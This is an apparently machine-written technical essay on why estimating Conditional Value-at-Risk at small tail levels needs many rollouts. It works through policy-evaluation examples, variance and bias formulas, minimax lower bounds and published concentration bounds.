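# Estimating CVaR at small levels: why it takes many samples, and what conservative exponential bounds save

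## What is CVaR, and why do safety evaluators use it at small levels?

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) measures how bad the worst outcomes of an uncertain process are. At level α, it is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so CVaR at level 0.05 averages the worst 5%. The measure comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. Engineers who test robots, control systems and learned software have since adopted it.

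In those fields, the thing being tested is usually a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A rollout is one independent run of the policy from start to end. Each rollout produces a loss L, a number that is larger the worse the rollout went. The loss varies between rollouts because the environment is partly random, so an evaluator has to summarise a distribution of losses in one or two numbers.

CVaR lies between the mean, which is the usual summary, and the worst case, and α sets where. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger in a self-driving car would be content to hear that the car does not crash on average. They also point out that a car that planned for the worst case would stay parked. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, describe the same dilemma for a rescue robot in rubble, which may have no route if it plans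 for the worst case and may get trapped if it plans for the average.

### A ten-number example

Suppose that each of two policies has ten equally likely losses.

| | The ten losses, sorted | Mean | VaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Policy B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 20 | 3 | 3 | 12.5 |

The means agree because policy B's five harmless runs offset its one disastrous run. Value-at-Risk (VaR), the older tail measure, is also the same for both policies. VaR at level α is the smallest number z such that a rollout's loss L exceeds z with probability at most α, which is the (1−α)-quantile of the losses. With ten equally likely losses and α = 0.2, VaR is the eighth-smallest loss, which is 3 for both policies. Policy B's VaR would still be 3 if its loss of 20 were 20,000.

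Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the smallest loss among the worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss among them. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, notes that a VaR limit constrains how often failures happen but gives no information about how severe they are. In the table, CVaR is the average of the last two numbers in each list, and it differs between the policies.

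Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found this gap in trained policies. They used navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. Each safety violation adds to a run's cost, and they set a budget of 25 per run. On one task, policies trained with the CPO algorithm had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139. This was the only one of nine pairings of algorithm and task in which the mean met the budget. In the other eight, the mean was enough to reveal a problem but understated its size, since the worst tenth of runs averaged between 4 and 18 times the budget. The CPO policies also did the task poorly, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best policies.

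Another defect of VaR is that the VaR of a total loss can exceed the sum of the individual VaRs. Suppose two robots fail independently, each causing a loss of 1 with probability 0.04. At α = 0.05, each robot has a VaR of 0, but the VaR of their total loss is 1 because the chance that at least one fails is about 0.078, which is more than 0.05. CVaR is 0.8 for each robot and about 1.03 for the pair, less than the sum of 1.6. The CVaR of a total loss never exceeds the sum of the individual CVaRs. This property, called subadditivity, is one of four that make a risk measure "coherent", and CVaR has all four. The other three are that a loss that is always at least as large as another is rated at least as risky, that adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to the risk, and that multiplying the loss by a positive factor multiplies the risk by the same factor. According to Majumdar and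 Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

### Three ways to write the same number

**The tail average.** CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α:

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(L) du

If the losses have a continuous distribution, CVaR equals the conditional mean E[L | L ≥ VaR_α(L)], hence the name. With discrete losses the two can differ, because the tail may include only part of an outcome's probability. For policy B at α = 0.15, the worst 15% includes all of the probability of losing 20 and half of the probability of losing 5, so CVaR is (0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 5)/0.15 = 15. The conditional mean includes all of the probability of losing 5 and is 12.5, which is too low. Acerbi and Tasche give a formula that subtracts the excess probability at the boundary. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999)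 assumed continuous losses for simplicity in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, and extended the theory to discrete losses in a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

**The minimum over a threshold.** Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result was that CVaR is also the solution of a small minimisation problem:

CVaR_α(L) = min over s of { s + E[max(L − s, 0)]/α }

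Here s is a trial threshold. The formula adds s to the average amount by which losses exceed s, divided by α. Raising s slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(L > s)/α times that amount, so the two changes balance where P(L > s) = α, which is at VaR. For policy B at α = 0.2, the formula gives 15 at s = 0, 12.5 at both s = 3 and s = 5, and 15 at s = 10. The minimum is flat between 3 and 5, and its left end is the VaR. An evaluator can therefore compute CVaR by minimizing over s, without finding VaR first. Because CVaR is the minimum, any s, even a badly chosen one, gives a number at least as large as CVaR.

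**The worst reweighting.** Suppose that someone may change the probabilities of the outcomes, subject to the rule that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. CVaR is the largest mean loss that this person can produce:

CVaR_α(L) = max over ξ of E[ξL], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The weight ξ is the density of the new distribution relative to the old one. For policy B at α = 0.2, each outcome starts with probability 0.1, which the reweighting can raise to at most 0.5. The worst reweighting puts probability 0.5 on the loss of 20 and 0.5 on the loss of 5, giving a mean of 12.5. This form of CVaR is useful when real conditions may differ from test conditions. If CVaR at level 0.01 is below some limit, the mean loss is also below that limit in every environment that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as it was in testing. The guarantee doesn't cover environments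 with outcomes that were impossible in testing.

In the reweighting form, the cap on ξ is 1 when α = 1, so no reweighting is possible and CVaR equals the mean. As α shrinks, the cap rises, so CVaR rises or stays the same. As α approaches 0, all the weight can move onto the worst outcomes, and CVaR approaches the maximum loss, or grows without limit if losses have no maximum.

### Signs and levels differ between sources

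Papers define the level of CVaR in different ways, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which definition each one uses. Tetteh and Fleming use α for the fraction of runs in the tail, and Akella and colleagues use β for the same thing. Rockafellar and Uryasev use β for the fraction outside the tail, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and use α for a loss threshold. Their 0.95 is therefore a level of 0.05 in the other notation. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) also sets the level by the fraction outside the tail, so its CVaR at 0.9 is the average over the hardest 10% of tasks. From here on, α is always the fraction of worst outcomes, so a small α means a rare tail.

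The sign convention also varies, so a higher CVaR is better when it is computed on returns but worse when it is computed on losses. Acerbi and Tasche start from profit and negate the average, while Simeone works with utility, where the tail is at the low end. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, average the lowest returns. In one of their examples, the return is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.04, 0.08 and 0.88, and the worst 10% of runs have an average return of 0.3. The same tail has a CVaR of 0.7 if loss is defined as one minus the return.

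### The loss of a whole run

A rollout passes through many states, and the evaluator has to turn them into one loss. Tetteh and Fleming add up the cost of every step. Safety analysis in control engineering often takes the worst moment instead. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, start from a set of states in which the system ought to remain, and a function g that measures how far a state lies outside it. Inside the set, g is zero or negative. With X_t for the state at time t, the loss of the run is the largest violation at any time:

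G = max over t = 0, 1, …, T of g(X_t)

One example is a thermostat that should hold a room between 20 and 21 °C, with g(x) = max(x − 21, 20 − x). A run with readings of 20.4, 20.9, 21.3 and 20.8 has violations of −0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, so the maximum violation is G = 0.3. A sum and a maximum can rank runs differently. Thirty readings that are each 0.1 degrees too warm have the same sum as one reading that is 3 degrees too warm, but their maxima are 0.1 and 3. The maximum is the natural choice when a single large excursion does the damage, as when a tank overflows.

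Chapman and colleagues then ask from which starting states some policy can keep the CVaR of G at or below a chosen limit. Their framework includes the more familiar question of how likely a violation is. If g is 1 outside the set and 0 inside it, G is 1 for every run that ever leaves the set and 0 for the rest, so the mean of G is the probability of a violation.

### Two running examples

Two loss distributions are simple enough for exact calculation and differ in the respects that matter later. One is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its VaR at level α is the normal quantile z that leaves probability α above it, and its CVaR is φ(z)/α, where φ is the normal density. The other belongs to what may be called the rare-failure policy, which has a loss of 1 with probability p and a loss of 0 otherwise. When p is at most α, the worst fraction α of runs contains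 all the failures, and harmless runs make up the rest of it. The average over that fraction is

CVaR_α(L) = (p × 1 + (α − p) × 0)/α = p/α

and when p exceeds α, CVaR is 1. The table takes p to be one in a thousand.

| Level α | Normal losses: VaR | Normal losses: CVaR | Rare failure, p = 0.001: VaR | Rare failure, p = 0.001: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0 | 0.1 |
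| 0.001 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 3.72 | 3.96 | 1 | 1 |

Software that computes CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above the quantile can give the wrong value for the rare-failure policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting tail metrics for systems that fail in the tail, but it uses this calculation. The calculation works for response times, the continuous quantity for which the book introduces it. For the rare-failure policy at α = 0.01, the quantile is 0 and every loss is at or above 0, so the calculation returns the overall mean of 0.001 instead of the correct 0.1.

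The right-hand column shows why evaluators want small levels. At α = 0.1 the policy's CVaR is 0.01, which looks reassuring only because 99 of every 100 runs in the "worst tenth" are harmless. CVaR reaches the full loss of 1 only once α has fallen to the failure probability, so an evaluator who worries about harms that occur once in a thousand runs needs a level of about 0.001. If the loss is always 0 or 1, CVaR adds no information beyond p, and reporting p would do as well. Majumdar and Pavone make a similar allowance for limits on the probability of yes-or-no events such as collisions. CVaR is useful when failures differ in severity. With normal losses the choice of level matters much less, since CVaR only roughly doubles as α falls by a factor of a thousand.

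Small levels also require more testing. Only about one rollout in a thousand falls in the worst 0.1%. A rollout may take hours on a physical robot, and Bourigault and colleagues note that one in a language-model workflow may take several model calls. Chapman and colleagues remark that small α is of greater interest for safety-critical systems but requires more samples. They offer an upper bound on CVaR, built from the expectation of an exponential, which they consider easier to estimate. How many rollouts does an evaluator need before reporting CVaR at a small level, and would fewer be enough for a conservative substitute that may overstate the risk but does not understate it?

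## Why does the estimate get noisier as the level shrinks?

The standard estimator of CVaR requires no model of the policy or its environment. An evaluator runs n independent rollouts and averages the αn largest losses. With 1,000 rollouts and α = 0.05, the estimate is the mean of the 50 largest losses. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it applies the definition of CVaR to the n observed losses, each with probability 1/n, instead of to the unknown distribution.

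If αn is not a whole number, the loss at the boundary gets a fractional weight. With 150 rollouts at α = 0.01, αn is 1.5, so the estimate is the worst loss plus half of the second-worst, divided by 1.5. *Asymptotic Expansion and Bounds for the Bias of Empirical Tail Value-at-Risk* (Gribkova, Su and Wang, 2026) shows that rounding αn up to get a simple average, here of the two worst losses, can only lower the estimate, which already tends to be too low.

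### The effective tail sample

Only about αn of the n rollouts enter the average, and these are the effective tail sample. With 1,000 rollouts, that is 100 at α = 0.1, 10 at α = 0.01 and 1 at α = 0.001. The other rollouts affect the estimate only through their number, which determines where the tail begins in the sorted list. Their losses could have been much smaller without changing the estimate.

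Once αn falls below 1, the estimate is the largest observed loss and no longer changes as α shrinks. The largest of 1,000 standard normal losses averages 3.24, which is slightly below the true CVaR of 3.37 at α = 0.001 and far below the 3.96 at α = 0.0001.

The evaluator also has to estimate the true VaR, where the tail begins, and uses the smallest loss in the tail sample to do so. At α = 0.01, on average 10 rollouts in 1,000 exceed the true VaR, with a standard deviation of about 3 between test campaigns. In a campaign with 14 such rollouts, the estimate averages only the ten largest losses and will probably be too high. In a campaign with 6, the average includes four losses from below the true VaR, which pull it down.

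### Where the variance comes from

Two actuaries, Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, developed a simple formula for the variance in large samples (CTE, conditional tail expectation, is the insurance industry's name for CVaR). The minimum form of CVaR from the previous section leads to it quickly. As Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, write it, the plug-in estimate is

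estimate = min over s of { s + (1/(αn)) Σ max(Lᵢ − s, 0) }

where Lᵢ is the loss of rollout i. The expression in braces is nearly flat around its minimum. In a large sample, its value at the true VaR is therefore almost the same as the minimum:

estimate ≈ VaR + (1/(αn)) × (the sum of all excesses over VaR)

The sum varies because the excesses differ in size and because their number differs between campaigns. The number of excesses has mean αn and variance α(1−α)n, and each excess averages CVaR − VaR. The standard rule for the variance of a random number of random terms gives αn × Var(L | L > VaR) + α(1−α)n × (CVaR − VaR)² for the sum. Dividing by (αn)² gives

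Var(estimate) ≈ [ Var(L | L > VaR) + (1−α)(CVaR − VaR)² ] / (αn)

The conditional variance in the bracket is the severity term, which measures how much the bad losses vary. The squared distance between CVaR and VaR is the cut-off term, which reflects the error added by not knowing where the tail begins. The denominator is the effective tail sample, and it is the main reason the estimate gets noisier at small levels. At a fixed n, dividing α by 100 multiplies the standard error by 10 if the bracket stays the same.

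Dividing the standard deviation of the worst αn losses by √(αn) understates the standard error, because it treats those losses as an ordinary random sample and leaves out the cut-off term. For normal losses at α = 0.01, the result is only about two-thirds of the correct standard error.

The formula also has conditions. Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, write the same variance as a double integral. They show that the errors are normally distributed in large samples if this variance is finite and the quantile function has no jump at 1−α. Manistre and Hancock (2008), in their later *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"*, warn that no set of formulas works in all circumstances and advise analysts to test the approximation on each application.

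### The cost for normal losses

For the standard normal distribution, the severity term is 1 + VaR × CVaR − CVaR², so we can compute it from the VaR and CVaR values in the earlier table. The next table shows how many rollouts it takes to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

| Level α | Severity term | Cut-off term | Rollouts needed | Of these, in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.169 | 0.202 | 371 | 37 |
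| 0.05 | 0.138 | 0.166 | 608 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 2,105 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.077 | 14,437 | 14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 109,428 | 11 |

The number of rollouts grows a little more slowly than 1/α. It increases by a factor of 6.9, rather than 10, when α falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and by a factor of 7.6 when α falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Both terms in the bracket shrink because the normal tail narrows. Losses beyond VaR exceed it by an average of 0.42 at α = 0.05 but only 0.24 at α = 0.0001, so fewer tail samples are needed for the same precision.

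Barron, Egger and colleagues (2023), in *Provable bounds for noise-free expectation values computed from noisy samples*, found the same narrowing when they used CVaR to correct for noise in quantum computers. In their derivation, the severity term for normal losses falls roughly as 1/VaR². Their general variance formula omits the cut-off term, which shrinks at about the same rate. The formula therefore correctly describes how the variance grows as α shrinks, but gives only about half the variance.

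### Heavier tails cost more

In an exponential tail, the excess over the VaR has the same distribution however high the VaR is, so the number of rollouts needed grows almost exactly as 1/α. In heavier tails, the excesses get larger as α falls. *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) shows that, in general, the variance grows in proportion to α^(−1−2γ), where the tail index γ is 0 for normal and exponential tails and larger for heavier ones. The variance is finite only if γ is below 1/2.

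Insurance losses are often modeled with a Pareto distribution. If the probability of a loss above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1, then γ is 1/3, and each tenfold reduction in α multiplies the rollouts needed for a fixed standard error by 10^(5/3), or about 46. But the CVaR of these losses also roughly doubles with each reduction, and few evaluators would insist on the same absolute precision for a larger number. The next table therefore uses a standard error of 5% of CVaR.

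| Level α | Rollouts, normal losses | Rollouts, Pareto losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 570 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 1,190 | 17,700 |
| 0.001 | 5,090 | 178,000 |
| 0.0001 | 27,900 | 1,780,000 |

On this relative scale the Pareto cost grows as 1/α, and at α = 0.0001 it is more than 60 times the normal cost.

Even these counts may be too low for Pareto losses, because a standard error is a poor guide to the chance of a very large miss. Bartl and Eckstein simulated a million campaigns of 3,250 losses each, from a Pareto distribution with a tail so heavy that its variance is barely finite. They estimated CVaR at α = 0.1, so each campaign had 325 losses in its tail. The largest error was more than ten times the true value. A single enormous loss can cause an error this large, since the estimate gives it a weight of 1/325. Bartl and Eckstein also prove that, for tails like this one, the chance of missing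 by a fixed multiple of the large-sample standard deviation falls only about as fast as 1/n, whereas for normal losses it falls exponentially.

The usual confidence intervals require finite variance. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) point out in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* that this requirement excludes many heavy-tailed losses, including some whose CVaR is finite.

### When most campaigns see one failure or none

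The rare-failure policy, with p = 0.001, has a true CVaR of p/α = 0.1 at α = 0.01. If an evaluator runs 1,000 rollouts, the tail sample is the ten worst. It includes failures first and then harmless runs to make up the rest, so the estimate is the number of failures among those ten, divided by 10.

Barron and colleagues work out the standard error for this kind of yes-or-no loss. When α is larger than p, it is

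√(p(1−p)/n) / α

which comes to 0.1 here, as large as the CVaR itself. The chance that 1,000 rollouts contain no failure is 0.999^1000, or 37%, and those campaigns report a CVaR of zero. Another 37% see one failure and report the correct 0.1. About 18% see two and report 0.2, and the remaining 8% report 0.3 or more.

The campaigns that report zero are a particular problem because their data contain no sign of the error. All 1,000 losses are the same, so the standard error the evaluator calculates from them is also zero.

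Dividing the standard error by p/α gives the relative error, √((1−p)/(pn)), which does not depend on α. For this policy, the estimate at α = 0.1 is 0.01 give or take 0.01, which is as unreliable in relative terms as the estimate at α = 0.01. The number of failures in the data limits the precision. A relative error of 5% takes about 400 failures, and so about 400,000 rollouts, at any level well above p.

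### The estimate is too low on average

The minimum form also explains why the plug-in estimate understates CVaR on average, which makes the risk look smaller than it is in a safety test. If s were the true VaR, the expected value of the expression in braces would be exactly CVaR. The estimator instead uses the s that makes the expression smallest for the sampled losses, so its result is never above the value at the true VaR and is usually somewhat below it.

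Gribkova and colleagues derive the size of this bias for losses with a continuous density f around VaR. To leading order, the average shortfall is

(1−α) / (2n × f(VaR))

The density appears in the formula because observations are far apart where it is low, which makes the cut-off hard to place. The density at VaR is usually lower for smaller levels and heavier tails. For 1,000 normal losses, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.005 at α = 0.05, 0.019 at α = 0.01 and 0.148 at α = 0.001. The last figure is slightly too large, since the true shortfall is 3.37 − 3.24, or 0.13. For the Pareto losses above, the shortfall at α = 0.01 is about 0.077, four times that for normal losses.

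With a tail sample of ten or more, the bias is small compared with the noise. In the campaigns of the first table it is around 0.01, a tenth of the standard error. It becomes serious when the tail sample shrinks to a few rollouts. For example, the rare-failure policy has a true CVaR of 1 at α = 0.001. With 1,000 rollouts the tail sample is a single run, so the estimate is 1 in 63% of campaigns and 0 in the other 37%, and averages 0.63. No estimate can exceed 1 to offset the zeros. With 10,000 rollouts, the average is still only about 0.87. The formula of Gribkova and colleagues does not apply here, because the quantile function jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at this level, and the bias shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

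No general correction removes the problem. Ko, Russo and Shyamalkumar (2009), in *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE*, proved that no unbiased estimator exists without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The bootstrap is a popular partial remedy, which draws new samples from the observed losses and uses them to estimate the bias. According to *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024), bootstrap estimates still tend to understate risk, because the observed losses lack the extreme cases. For example, if a campaign has no failures, its resamples have none either.

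### What a typical test budget buys

The October 2026 study by Tetteh and Fleming illustrates current practice. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 as the mean cost of the ten worst. For most results they repeated this with three separately trained policies, but they used only one for one of the nine algorithm-task pairings in their first comparison. They list the ten-episode tail as a limitation.

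Ten episodes are enough for the study's main finding, because the tail costs were so far over the budget that even a 50% error would not change the conclusion. They are less reliable when the estimate is close to the budget. In the study, a method counts as safe on a task only if every policy it produced has an estimated CVaR within the budget of 25. On a walking task called Walker2d, four of the five policies from the study's own method met this limit, but the fifth had an estimate of 28.3. That policy's ten worst episodes cost 283 in total, and a total of 250 would have passed. A single episode could account for the difference of 33, because an episode in this task can cost up to 1,000.

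The standard deviations that Tetteh and Fleming report measure how much the estimates differ between trained policies. They combine real differences between the policies with the noise from having only ten episodes in the tail, so they aren't enough to determine the size of the sampling error. On one navigation task, for instance, the mean estimate was 204 and the standard deviation was 139.

At α = 0.01, the same 100 episodes would leave only one in the tail, so the estimate would be the cost of the worst episode. There would also be a 37% chance that none of the 100 episodes came from the policy's true worst 1%. Keeping ten episodes in the tail would take 1,000 episodes per policy at α = 0.01 and 10,000 at α = 0.001. An episode in these tasks lasts up to 1,000 steps, and most of the policies trained for a million steps. Testing a policy at α = 0.01 could therefore take as many steps as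 training it, and testing it at α = 0.001 could take ten times as many.

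## Can any estimator avoid the cost?

The plug-in estimate makes little use of most rollouts, but comparing two policies shows that there is a limit to how much more any estimator can get from the same data.

### Two policies that look the same

One policy never fails, so its loss is always 0. Another fails with probability α, with a loss of 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. Their CVaRs at level α are 0 and 1, the largest possible gap for losses between 0 and 1. But with probability (1−α)^n, n rollouts of the faulty policy contain no failures, so the evaluator sees n zeros, just as with the safe policy. Any estimator then returns the same answer for both policies, and that answer is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

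To keep the chance of such a list at or below 5%, the evaluator needs (1−α)^n ≤ 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1−α) is about −α for small α, this takes about 3/α rollouts. The exact numbers are 299 at α = 0.01 and 2,995 at α = 0.001, which give an effective tail sample of about three in both cases.

A conservative estimator still needs many samples to show that a policy is safe. If an evaluator reported a CVaR of 1 after every failure-free campaign shorter than 3/α, the report would never understate the faulty policy's risk. But the safe policy would get the same report, so no policy could pass a campaign that short.

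The argument applies to any estimator computed from the losses alone, including an average of exponentials. It does not apply if the evaluator has other information, such as a model of the system or reason to believe that serious failures come with a larger number of near misses.

### The cost of a given accuracy

Telling a CVaR of 0 from a CVaR of 1 is the easiest case. An evaluator usually wants to estimate CVaR to within some error ε, and the number of samples needed then grows as 1/(αε²). *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) explains why with a construction called tail embedding, which places an ordinary averaging problem inside the worst fraction α of cases.

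Start with a quantity a that lies between 0 and 1 and has an unknown mean. For each rollout, toss a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, draw a value of a and make it the loss. On tails, the loss is 0. The heads make up the worst fraction α of rollouts, so the CVaR of the loss should be the mean of a. The minimum form of CVaR confirms this:

- At s = 0, the formula gives E[L]/α, which is the mean of a.
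- At a positive s, it gives the mean of the larger of a and s, which is at least as large.
- At a negative s, it gives the mean of a plus a penalty of |s|(1−α)/α.

The minimum is therefore the mean of a.

Suppose a method could estimate CVaR to within ε from n rollouts. A statistician who wanted the mean of a could then toss n coins that land heads with probability α, record a real sample of a for each head and a zero for each tail, and run the method on the result. This uses only about αn real samples. Mansouri supplies 4αn so that heads rarely outnumber the available samples. But any method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to estimate a mean to within ε, so αn must be at least of that order, and n at least of order 1/(αε²).

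If a is a yes-or-no quantity with a mean near one half, estimating that mean to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 100 samples. The corresponding CVaR problem takes about 10,000 rollouts at α = 0.01 and 100,000 at α = 0.001. Halving the margin quadruples each number. These figures assume that the evaluator can see which rollouts came up heads. If the evaluator sees only the losses, the plug-in estimate needs about twice as many rollouts, because a harmless tail case looks the same as a run outside the tail.

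Knowing where the tail begins would not remove the need for many samples. In the construction, the best threshold is always s = 0, and the evaluator may be told this in advance. Mansouri makes the same point about privacy, the paper's main subject, where protecting individual records adds an error of order 1/(αn).

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) derives the same scaling from the amount of evidence each trial gives. It compares an option that fails with probability α with one that fails slightly less often. For the two CVaRs to differ by Δ, the failure probabilities need to differ by only αΔ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence one trial gives for one hypothesis over another, is then at most 2αΔ² when Δ is small. For two coins with heads probabilities near one half that differ by Δ, it is about 2Δ². A trial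 of the rarely failing option therefore gives roughly α times as much evidence as a coin toss, so an evaluator needs about 1/α times as many trials.

Wang and colleagues apply this to a learner that chooses repeatedly among several options and wants the best CVaR. They show that, in the worst case, the learner's total shortfall relative to always choosing the best option grows as 1/√α.

A third lower bound applies to training. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider algorithms that search for the parameters with the lowest CVaR, where each query returns the loss and gradient of one randomly drawn case. They prove that in the worst case any such algorithm needs on the order of 1/(αε²) queries to come within ε of the best CVaR. The proof again uses two distributions that are hard to tell apart, both close to a yes-or-no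 event of probability α. The bound holds even with a single parameter to tune, and even if each query reveals the whole loss function for its case. Training searches for a good policy, whereas an evaluator measures an existing one, but in both tasks the obstacle is that informative cases are rare.

These are all minimax results, so they describe how well the best method does on the distribution that is hardest for it. By that standard, the plug-in estimate is close to optimal. Mansouri shows that for losses between 0 and 1 its error is at most of order 1/√(αn), which matches the lower bound, so a better estimator can reduce the worst-case error by only a constant factor. Comparing M policies on the same test cases requires roughly log M times as many cases, because the largest of the M errors has to be small.

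Real problems may be easier. When Levy and colleagues trained image classifiers, the bias from computing CVaR on batches became negligible at batch sizes as small as 10, though their theory only weakly suggests this. But an evaluator usually can't tell beforehand whether a new policy is an easy case.

### What the guarantees achieve

Someone who has to approve a policy needs a number, which a concentration inequality can provide because it includes the constants that orders of magnitude leave out. It limits the probability that an estimate is off by more than a given margin. Adding that margin to the estimate gives an upper confidence bound, which lies above the true CVaR with probability at least 1−δ. The formulas below are for losses between 0 and 1. For any other range, the margins scale with its width.

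Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, treats the two directions of error separately. With probability at least 1−δ in each case,

CVaR ≤ estimate + √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn))

CVaR ≥ estimate − (1/α) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

As α shrinks, the upper margin grows as 1/√α, which matches the lower bounds above, while the lower margin grows as 1/α. The lower margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of quantities with a limited range. With the threshold s fixed at VaR, the estimate is at most the average of s + max(L − s, 0)/α, and each term in that average can vary by as much as 1/α. Hoeffding's inequality uses only this range, so the margin is no smaller even though the excess over s is zero in all but a fraction α of rollouts. The upper margin matters more for safety tests because it guards against understating the risk.

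According to Wang and colleagues, Brown's result requires a continuous loss distribution, which excludes yes-or-no failures. An evaluator can meet this requirement by adding a tiny random number to every loss. Neither CVaR nor its estimate then changes by more than the size of that number.

The upper bound in Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) does not require a continuous loss distribution. It uses a confidence band around the observed distribution of losses and equals the CVaR of the worst distribution in that band. This worst distribution is the observed one with a probability of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) moved from the mildest losses to the maximum loss. If the moved probability is α or more, it fills the whole tail, and the bound equals the maximum loss regardless of the data. With δ = 0.05, this happens in every campaign shorter than about 15,000 rollouts at α = 0.01, or about 1.5 million at α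 = 0.001.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound for both directions at once, for any loss between 0 and 1, continuous or not:

|estimate − CVaR| ≤ √(3 ln(2/δ)/(αn)) + 15 ln(2/δ)/(αn)

It requires n to be at least 25 ln(2/δ), or 93 rollouts at δ = 0.05. It uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for variance as well as range. A quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and is non-zero with probability α has variance at most α, so the factor 1/α becomes 1/√α.

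The next table compares the margins at α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Guarantee | Margin, n = 10,000 | Margin, n = 100,000 | Rollouts before the margin falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, upper | 0.45 | 0.14 | 2,050 |
| Brown, lower | 1.22 | 0.39 | 15,000 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller, upper | bound is always 1 | at most 0.39 | 15,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, both | 0.89 | 0.16 | 8,600 |

A margin of 1 or more is uninformative, since the losses cannot exceed 1. The figures for Wang and colleagues use the formula as they state it, but the steps of their proof give a first term nearly twice as large, which would make the margins about 1.2 and 0.25.

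At n = 100,000, the Thomas and Learned-Miller margin is 0.39 if the mildest losses in the tail are 0, and about half that if they are around 0.5. The bound is more competitive at larger α, where the moved probability is a small part of the tail.

All four need far more rollouts than the minimum set by the two-policy argument, which is about 300 at this level. Suppose all 10,000 losses in a campaign are 0. The evaluator then has 95% confidence that the probability of a loss above 0 is at most about 3 in 10,000. Since no loss exceeds 1, CVaR is at most 0.0003/0.01 = 0.03. Brown's upper bound for the same data is 0.45, fifteen times as large, because its margin is the same for every distribution and data set. Better inequalities could therefore save many rollouts in easy cases like this one, but none could clear a policy in fewer than about 3/α rollouts.

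### No upper bound without an assumption

Each of these upper bounds relies on a known maximum loss. Thomas and Learned-Miller's published paper claimed that its upper bound did not depend on the maximum, but *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this. The bound needs the maximum loss but not the minimum.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose an evaluator uses a procedure that is supposed to give a valid 95% upper confidence bound on CVaR for every loss distribution. After 10,000 rollouts with no losses, it gives some finite bound U. Consider a policy that loses H in one run in 10,000 and nothing otherwise. Its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.01 × H. In 37% of campaigns of 10,000 rollouts, this policy shows no losses, so the procedure gives U. If H is larger than 100 × U, then U is below the policy's CVaR in all of those campaigns, and the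 procedure is wrong at least 37% of the time instead of at most 5%.

More rollouts do not help, because for any n there is a policy that fails once in n runs with a loss large enough to break the bound. Mansouri also expects that no guarantee can hold for all distributions unless the losses are bounded or their tail is regular in some way.

The problem affects only upper bounds. If losses cannot be negative, an evaluator can cap them at any value and compute a lower confidence bound for the capped losses, which is also valid for the real ones. Without an assumption about the largest possible loss, test data can therefore show that a policy is dangerous but not that it is safe.

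Even a known maximum can be far above the losses that matter. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 episodes per policy on a walking task where an episode can cost up to 1,000, the budget is 25, and α is 0.1. A policy that costs 1,000 with probability 0.0025, and nothing otherwise, has a CVaR of 25. Ruling out a higher CVaR with 95% confidence takes about 1,200 episodes without any cost, however the evaluator analyses them. With Brown's inequality, a margin of 25 takes about 330,000 episodes.

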